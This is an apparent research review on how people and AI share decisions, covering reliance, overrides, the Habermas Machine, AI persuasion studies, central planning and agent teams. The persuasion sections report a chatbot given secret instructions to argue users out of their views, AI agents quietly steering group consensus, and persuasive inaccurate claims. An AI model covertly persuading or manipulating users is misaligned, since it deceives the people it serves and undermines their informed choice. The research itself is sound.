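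Over-reliance can worsen even when average accuracy improves. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people judge, among other things, whether AI systems had deceived someone or planned something unsafe. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they made different mistakes, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have reached 78.0%. When Google's Gemini helped people by dividing each question into smaller ones, their overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on questions Gemini had got wrong it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. They had become more accurate mainly by agreeing with the AI, which made them less useful for catching its mistakes. The drop is large, though the researchers did not isolate the effect of the help from other differences between the groups.

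Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Employees who fear looking replaceable may also ignore good advice when a manager can see who follows it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) points out that how others see an employee can affect promotion and layoffs.

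To avoid both mistakes, a person has to know when the AI is more likely than they are to be right. The AI's own confidence is a poor guide so far. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Shi and colleagues tried several ways of choosing between people and AI in 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and models. Even the best method for each combination did slightly worse, on average, than always using either the people or the AI, whichever was better overall.

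Practice may help more. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice but people got no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better (*g* = 0.30), but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no benefit. None of the experiments gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so something else may explain the difference. Many jobs give even less feedback than these experiments did. For example, a recruiter who rejects a candidate on AI's advice rarely finds out how well that person would have done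 the job.

### Who may overrule whom

Organisations must decide who has the final say when a person and an AI system disagree. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements in a classroom experiment with 69 participants, who managed the stock of a simulated business. In one, a language model recommended each order and the participant decided. In the other, the model decided and the participant could offer guidance every four periods. Participants with the final say scored 0.534 on the researchers' profit measure, compared with 0.482 for the model alone and 0.464 for participants who could only give guidance.

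Participants with the final say did well partly because they noticed missing deliveries. Some orders never arrived, but a standard formula kept counting them as on the way, so it recommended ordering too little. The model sometimes followed the formula, and participants corrected it. Baek and colleagues warn that a stronger model, or a better way of giving it guidance, could narrow or reverse the difference.

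People with experience of a job don't always overrule an algorithm well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in an American city where an algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant. 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked. These decisions date from 2016 to 2020, according to the NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, and the algorithm produced simple risk scores. The differences between judges still matter, because a rule that lets everyone overrule the AI, or nobody, would ignore them.

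Organisations can also influence how people use their authority. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment in which encouraging loan officers to question AI recommendations made their decisions more accurate and fairer.

### Managers, staff and the division of gains

Some overrides are bad because the person making them wants something different from the organisation. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes managers who could change a model's advice on which products a shop should stock. Removals of recommended products made up 7% of their changes in company-owned shops and 37% in independent shops, whose owners preferred to stock less. The independent shops often missed sales as a result. The managers may have understood the model well but wanted to keep the owners happy.

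Performance reviews create a similar conflict. In an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys, described in BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, managers who could depart from an algorithm's ratings did so to protect their relationships with staff, which brought back the bias the algorithm was meant to remove. If the company has a fixed sum for bonuses, a generous rating for one employee takes money from another. But an algorithm can also misjudge someone whose best work leaves no record, and then only a manager with some discretion can correct the rating.

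*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites research showing that a manager may prefer an employee's judgement even when AI is more accurate, because an employee who expects AI to decide has less reason to think the matter through. But when AI advice goes to supervisors or head office instead of the person doing the work, that person may lose any real say in the decision while keeping the same job title.

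Workers on platforms that manage them by algorithm accepted, negotiated or resisted the controls depending on whether they felt the system respected their professional autonomy, according to field research cited by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. In a pharmaceutical company, AI that researchers had tailored to salespeople's ways of thinking improved sales performance, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. Without the tailoring, salespeople could be worse off with AI than without it, partly because it created conflicts over their roles.

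Staff do not necessarily share the benefit when AI raises output. In an experiment at Procter & Gamble, individuals working with AI produced proposals of about the same quality as pairs working without it, so two employees could produce two proposals instead of one. The company could use this to develop more products or to employ fewer people. Participants with AI reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety, but only after a single day, and the experiment did not measure pay or job losses.

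The gains also vary among staff. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, describe a telemarketing experiment in which skilled salespeople benefited most from AI. In a customer-support experiment, less skilled staff benefited most, and the most skilled did slightly worse. This may be because the companies divided the work differently. The telemarketing AI worked in sequence with the salespeople, while the support AI suggested replies during conversations that novices could use unchanged.

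Employees can also lose skills by using AI. Heydari cites a field experiment in which students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better while they had it, but after losing access did worse than students who had never used it. A version designed for tutoring largely avoided the problem. A similar loss of skill at work would weaken an employee's position when asking for a raise or looking for another job. It could also make AI look more useful than it is. In Heydari's example, a person's score falls from 90 to 85 with AI and from 80 to 70 without it. The apparent benefit of AI rises from 10 to 15, although the person now does worse both with and without it.

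### Does human review protect quality?

Many organisations keep a person in charge of AI decisions to prevent mistakes. This works when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, as the inventory managers and the best judges did. FM magazine reports that managers' judgement can improve on a model's forecasts when past data are scarce or conditions are uncertain. But when the AI has the same information and is much more accurate, letting every reviewer overrule it will probably lower average accuracy.

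Average accuracy is the wrong measure when some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 answers from the AI in the earlier example, which is right 95% of the time. The reviewer corrects two mistakes but wrongly rejects ten good answers, so accuracy falls by eight percentage points. If each mistake that gets through would do ten times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the reviewer still prevents twice as much harm as they cause. This can justify human review of dangerous actions by a system that is usually right, provided that the reviewer can spot the danger. In one set of detailed plans for AI agents, the unaided groups in Shi and colleagues' experiment correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans. With two kinds of AI help, that fell to 81.2% and 84.9%. An organisation that wants an independent check should therefore ask for the reviewer's judgement before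 showing them the AI's.

It may also be better to use reviewers selectively. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Heydari describes, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them detect cancers. This cut the reading workload by 44.3% compared with having two radiologists read every scan without AI, while finding cancers at a similar rate. Later results showed that it missed fewer cancers without raising more false alarms. The trial shows that a hospital can reduce human review without making screening less accurate. It did not test AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists and AI achieved complementarity.

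## AI in politics: mediating between citizens and persuading them

A manager can end a disagreement inside a company by making a decision, but citizens have to argue and vote. AI systems can now take part in this process because they can often predict what people think and which wording they would accept. A mediator can use that ability to write a statement that people on different sides will endorse, and a persuader can use it to win people over to a position someone else has chosen.

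### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator was built at Google DeepMind and named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested this "Habermas Machine" with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In groups of about five, they considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another directly. Each question took about 15 minutes:

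1. Each person privately wrote a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafted many candidate statements for the group.
3. Another model predicted how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person had written.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the most promising statements.
5. People ranked those statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
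6. The machine used the criticisms to produce revised statements, and people voted again.

The voting rule affects which statement wins, so whoever chooses the rule has some power over the result. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up essay, gives the example of the Schulze method, which picks the statement that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. Suppose the candidates are A, "raise the minimum wage next year"; B, "raise it over five years and help small firms"; and C, "leave it alone". Three people rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Statement A wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, although two people like it least. A rule based only on the least satisfied person's ranking would pick B, which nobody ranks below second. The developers tried such a rule in an earlier system.

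### How well it mediated

In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator, with training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Independent raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The machine's larger advantage may be speed, since it took seconds and the human mediators took minutes.

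The comparison also left out the round of criticism, which was valuable. In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time. To test whether they simply liked the result of their own extra effort, the researchers had the machine write some revisions without the criticisms. People ranked these lower than the revisions that used the criticisms.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average after mediation, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. It did not change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, so mediation seems to do more than expose people to other views. However, the AI may not be essential,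 because an exploratory analysis found that views also converged when a group preferred the human mediator's statement.

The machine's original statements represented minorities in proportion to their size. On average, 29% of members held the minority view, and the statements gave it a weight of 29%, by a measure based on wording. After the criticisms, its weight rose to 36%, though opinions still moved towards the majority overall.

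Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly over three weekly sessions, with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers checked whether slanted statements could explain the shifts and found no significant link, though the estimate was in the direction that slanted statements would produce (*p* = 0.15). Every group used the machine, so the study cannot show how far opinions would have moved without it.

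Some critics object to the machine's aim. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it gives people a secondary role in their own deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. Their reply is a good one as long as the statement does record the disagreement, which is harder to check in larger groups.

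### Trials and public uses since 2025

AI facilitators have been less successful in live conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a real donation budget among charities, with five minutes of text chat before each decision. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. Participants still preferred having one, mainly because it made the discussion feel more inclusive, but neither the survey nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. The Habermas Machine could have done better because of its longer process, its special training or the vote on each statement.

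The facilitators also shifted the share of money given to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, though this maximum comes from an exploratory analysis and so probably overstates the typical effect. No group could have noticed such a shift in its own discussion, because it appears only in a comparison of many groups.

AI may be more useful before a discussion than during it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026), some participants first used a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without suggesting any. Their groups' discussions were 0.31 standard deviations better than those of groups that had not reflected beforehand, and the benefit was greatest where members disagreed. Using the chatbot only before the discussion also gives it less opportunity to steer the outcome.

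AI can influence a group without having an official role in it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents took part as ordinary members and affected what the group agreed on. Their influence did not simply grow with their number. An outsider might not be able to tell such an agreement from one that people had reached by themselves.

Public bodies have used related tools to summarise what citizens say. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes Engaged California, a state programme first used to consult people on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to help analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. Weinberg warns that such summaries can overstate agreement and leave out uncommon views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*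 (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions and also found that minority views were consistently under-represented. This finding relies on scores from another model, whose ratings matched people's only moderately well, so the scores are a rough guide to the size of the problem.

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could catch such mistakes because they read and criticised the statement. Someone who sends a comment to the city may never learn how the summary treated it. Weinberg suggests showing people how the software classified their comments and letting them report errors.

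*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* proposes a way to mediate among 1,000 people. The machine would find a statement for each of 100 tables of ten, then combine the statements ten at a time. People could inspect the result at every stage, but early omissions would be hard to repair. If three people at each table opposed a plan and their table's statement left out their opposition, the next stage would have no record of the 300 opponents.

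### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either a leading AI model or a human persuader. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

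The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how much each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Points moved by humans | AI's lead in points |
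|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the groups of human persuaders in the first two experiments.

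In another experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI almost certainly raised more.

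In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on more than 19,000 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Opinions of candidates may be harder to change than opinions of policies. In American trials described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a six-minute conversation moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100.

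### How the effects arise, and whether the claims are true

AI seems to persuade people better than human debaters do mainly because it supplies more information. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

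This restriction also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Nobody varied the number of claims on its own, so something that accompanies them could explain part of the effect. Even so, the results suggest that a large supply of relevant facts, or of statements that sound like facts, may be enough to persuade people without a detailed model of each listener.

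Accuracy mattered surprisingly little, as the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less, so whether a conversation informs people depends heavily on the model and on who instructs it.

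When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

These experiments paid people to discuss a political topic with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

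- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

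Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. On a proposal to pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month, hidden argument changed support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is compatible with a true effect between −1.6 and 3.7 points, so hidden argument may have had no effect on that question.

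The hidden version had few chances to work. People in that group had about 65 conversations each on average, and basic income came up in about two of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. To make it come up more often, the researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to every version of the chatbot, but 40% of the group still never encountered it.

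Rarity explains only part of the difference. Among people who received the argument because of the secret instructions, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. When the hidden version mentioned basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

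The comparison also favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. They cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted. As a rough guide, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks in an earlier test with the same participants, who were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. If the same share of the open conversation's effect survived, the remaining effect would still be about six times that of hidden argument.

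This is good evidence that a company can't change many minds on an issue by adding a discreet instruction to its chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about hidden influence in general, because the experiment covered one issue, the instruction was deliberately restrained, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive content. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues, where opinions are firmer, but a real shift of one point could still decide a close election.

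They also argue that hidden persuasion would drive away a company's customers. People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more inclined than users of the ordinary chatbot to say that theirs was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they trusted it as much as other users did and sent about as many messages. This loss of customers may therefore be too small, or too slow to appear, to deter a company with a strong political motive.

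### What separates a mediator from a persuader

People's opinions can change during mediation as well as persuasion, as they did in the Habermas Machine's groups. A system can also be described in neutral terms without being a mediator. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) audited a feature on the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain users' posts. Its explanations of posts about abortion leaned towards the pro-life side, and the audit traced this bias to one part of X's instructions. But open persuasion can correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

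The more important differences concern who controls the system, what people know about its purpose and whether they can refuse its influence.

| Use of AI | Who controls the aim | What people know | How they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Developers aim for broad endorsement, and participants shape the statement | An algorithm writes the statements | Rank a statement low, criticise it or keep their own view |
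| Open argument about basic income | Researchers choose the side | The chatbot is plainly arguing a case | Disagree or, in ordinary use, end the conversation |
| Hidden argument about basic income | Researchers choose the side | The study may include persuasive content | Notice the argument or stop using the chatbot |

Control can be shared to different degrees. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could change the statement but not the voting rule or the model's training. If rival campaigns in an election used equally persuasive models, their efforts could partly cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models would still have power over the contest, because they could decide which positions their models argue for.

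Full disclosure means telling people both that they are talking to AI and that it has been instructed to persuade them. The users in Velez and colleagues' experiment knew they were using a chatbot, but not that it had instructions to change their minds about basic income. Disclosure may not make arguments less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. But disclosure still lets people decide whether to listen, and gives them a reason to look for the other side's case.

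The freedom to refuse also depends on what people lose by refusing. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most studies of AI persuasion assign people to a conversation and leave aside whether they regard it as legitimate. Mediation can also put pressure on people. If a city accepted comments only through an AI mediator, anyone who refused to use it would lose their say. Some groups would be affected more than others because they are less willing to accept AI mediation, as *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports. An alternative, such as a public meeting or a written comment that an official reads, would make consent to mediation more meaningful.

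Outsiders can check some of this. Velez and colleagues suggest auditing chatbots by asking them the same questions over time and checking whether the answers become more political. Such an audit might miss the kind of persuasion they tested, because their chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters. An auditor using a new account with no stated opinions might see nothing unusual, and opposing arguments could cancel out in an average over many users. Auditors would need accounts that express different views. They could test a mediator by swapping the number of people on each side of a disagreement and checking whether the group statement changes to match.

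## Central control: what AI adds to the centre's knowledge and power

An authority that can make decisions for people doesn't have to persuade them, but it must know enough to decide well. Long before AI, economists argued about whether a central authority could know enough, in what became known as the socialist calculation debate. In 1920, Ludwig von Mises objected that a socialist state could not tell which uses of factories and machines were worthwhile, because nobody would buy or sell them and so they would have no genuine prices. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself.

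### Hayek's objection and Lange's computer

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no planning board could collect the knowledge it would need. Much of that knowledge concerns a particular place and moment, and some of it is tacit, which means people can use it but can't easily put it into words. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* quotes some of Hayek's examples, such as a shipper who fills half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities. A steamer might sail before the shipper could tell a planner about the empty space.

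A market can use such knowledge without collecting it. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and a distant builder switches to plastic pipes without hearing about the flood.

Lange returned to the argument in his essay *The Computer and the Market* (1967), where he claimed that a computer could solve an economy's equations in less than a second and that the market was an outdated calculating device. But someone still has to supply the computer with the right numbers, so Lange had answered only the part of Hayek's objection that concerned calculation.

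### How recorded know-how moves decisions to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens both parts of the objection, because it can record local know-how and process far more of it than a person could. In one of their examples, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers, who can each put effort into learning what their neighbourhood likes. No contract can specify that effort, so managers try only as hard as their expected share of the profits justifies. A manager who owns the café's ovens can bargain for a larger share, because they could carry on without the chain.

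Central ownership has a different advantage, which is that headquarters can make the cafés' decisions fit together. Let *λ* (lambda) be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. Let *α* be the fraction of that effort's value, without joint direction, that the manager could obtain alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide profits by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. Part of a manager's reward for effort is then the same whoever owns the ovens. The rest is proportional to *λ*/6 if headquarters owns them and to 1/6 + *α*/2 if the manager does. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive if

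*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

If a manager acting alone could obtain 20% of the value, joint direction must make effort more than 60% more valuable. Central ownership also strengthens headquarters' own incentive to invest, so it can be better even when *λ* is somewhat lower.

Now suppose that only the managers have the local know-how needed to use the ovens. Headquarters can't run the second café without its manager, so when it works with only the first manager, owning both sets of ovens adds nothing. The managers should then own the ovens, which is Hayek's conclusion in terms of property rights. But if AI can extract the know-how from sales records and transcripts, headquarters can own the know-how too, and the condition above applies again.

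Headquarters must also be able to use what it knows. With *N* cafés, of which it can process only *K*, the condition for central ownership becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*)[1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, joint direction must multiply the value of effort by more than 2.41 if headquarters can process 50 cafés, but by only more than 1.20 if it can process all 100.

Head offices took decisions away from some shops long before modern AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each shop would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the combined market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This is weaker evidence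 for their argument, because a large chain can still leave many decisions to its shops, and chains also grow for reasons unrelated to information.

### Secrets, surprises and goals

The café model assumes that AI makes the know-how transferable. A real manager might resist, because a manager who hands over both the know-how and the ovens can no longer carry on alone. Someone who expects this has a reason to leave their best methods out of the record, just as a factory manager who expects a higher target next year has a reason to understate what the factory can produce. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, similarly expect people with no stake in the gains to keep secret important information that AI companies need, and to resist surveillance. They propose letting groups of people bargain over how AI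 companies use their information, which would give those people a reason to share it.

Sensors and sales records let the centre learn some things without asking. Sales records show what customers bought, but not what they would have bought if the shop had stocked it. Records also go out of date. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may be better in turbulent periods, and that AI trained on past data can fail in rare situations. They expect both limits on central control to shrink as AI improves. However, if a chain takes its managers' know-how and stops rewarding them for acquiring more, it may learn little about the next change in local tastes.

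More knowledge would not settle what the centre should aim for. A town that can afford either a later bus or longer library hours could ask AI to predict who would use each, but residents who agreed on every prediction might still disagree about which service matters more. Any formula that combines their preferences favours some residents over others, as the choice of voting rule did in the Habermas Machine. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine would be more consistent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count such preferences, and laws that protect them, among the limits on centralisation.

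AI could also move knowledge from the centre to local decision-makers. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's headquarters has tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while the manual it gives to franchisees already sets out many local decisions. With AI that could forecast demand and manage stock, a restaurant owner might no longer need the chain. Online platforms such as Shopify already provide advanced tools to small sellers who make their own decisions, though such a service can itself become a centre, as with the shared pricing vendor RealPage.

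Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can also flow from the centre to local decision-makers, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on each other. Their argument is more convincing for a delivery network, where one late lorry disrupts many others, than for independent restaurants. The argument also depends on who has access to the best AI. If headquarters and franchisees can rent the same model, the centre's remaining advantages are its data and its authority to coordinate.

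### Teams of AI agents with and without a boss

Experiments with teams of AI agents can test the value of coordination more directly, because researchers can change who reports to whom and keep everything else the same. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared several arrangements on six sets of tasks. An agent could work alone, or several could work under a coordinator that divided the task and checked the results. Agents could also debate as equals, or work without contact while a program combined their answers. Teams and single agents had the same tools and overall computing budget. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

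The table shows average success rates on five of the six sets.

| Task | One agent | Coordinator | Equals | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% | about 55% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% | 17.0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

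On the sixth set, which involved typing commands to operate a computer, adding a coordinator lowered success from 34.4% to 27.8%.

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Making a wall in Minecraft takes only three steps, each dependent on the one before. Coordinated teams assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the materials, which every agent could already see. Their messages used up computing budget that a single agent could use for the task.

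Performance depended much more on whether a task could be divided than on whether the team had a coordinator. Teams with a coordinator did better than teams of equals on two of the five tasks in the table and worse on three, never by more than about five percentage points. The single agent is arguably the most centralised arrangement, since everything it learns stays in one place. Its success in Minecraft fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's view that a centre with enough capacity can do without delegates. The coordinated teams had a version of Hayek's problem, because their members had to compress what they knew into messages.

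Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in the software and command-line tests. But the statistical estimate that tests it most directly became uncertain under stricter checks, so 45% is only a rough guide. If the pattern holds, better models will need less coordination on today's tasks, though people may then give them larger tasks.

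A coordinator can stop mistakes from spreading. In a study by Kim and colleagues, when agents had no contact, one agent's error went straight into the combined answer. Coordinators compared the agents' work first, and contradictions appeared in 9.1% of cases, compared with 11.5% among agents working as equals and 12.3 to 18.7% for single agents. From records of the agents' work, the study estimated that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among agents with no contact, 7.8 among equals and 4.4 under a coordinator. These factors measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. Measured by failed tasks, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3.

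The workers' ability still mattered. In web research, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers, whichever company's models they used. A company that puts its best AI at headquarters and a cheaper, weaker one in its branches may be making a mistake.

In those experiments, a coordinator both divided the work and checked it. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested the power to order revisions on its own. Two teams with the same five roles and the same models wrote reports on 43 laptops using product details and customer reviews. The manager in one team could send work back up to twice, while the manager in the other could only comment.

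The team without that power wrote clearer and slightly more useful reports, scoring 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness against 4.62. Reports written under the stronger manager contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", and used about 50% more computing. Clarity was 0.14 points lower for each extra revision. The revisions are the more likely cause, because the first drafts written under the stronger manager closely resembled the other team's finished reports. Without that comparison, the evidence would be weak, since managers may order more revisions when a report is already going badly. AI models judged the quality, and a difference of 0.1 points might not matter to a human reader.

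Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work and does harm when the manager can only offer opinions. Their experiment supports the harm better than the benefit, since both teams got nearly all the checkable facts right. The financial results fit the benefit, because figures are easy to check and Kim and colleagues found the largest reduction in errors there. A mixture of central control and decentralisation may work better than either. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) compared eight ways of organising agents and found that a hybrid called Sequential did 14% better than a central coordinator and, in a smaller pilot, 44% better than full decentralisation.

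None of these experiments tests the objection about secrets. The agents shared a goal and had no jobs to protect, so they had no reason to mislead their coordinator. An organisation that replaces its branch managers with AI agents might therefore gain more from central control than one that gives AI to headquarters and keeps the managers.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

A government can use AI to control people as well as to coordinate them. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helped Chinese local governments prevent protest, and whether government purchases helped the companies that supplied it. They matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The contracts included 28,023 between public security agencies, such as the police, and facial-recognition companies.

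When a prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. After buying the technology, police forces hired fewer people and gave a larger share of the new jobs to desk staff.

This pattern could be a coincidence if, for example, fast-growing cities had both more protests and more money for technology. To address this, Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture with itself over time, and allowed for national trends and for differences in income, population and government revenue. They also found that purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more just after it.

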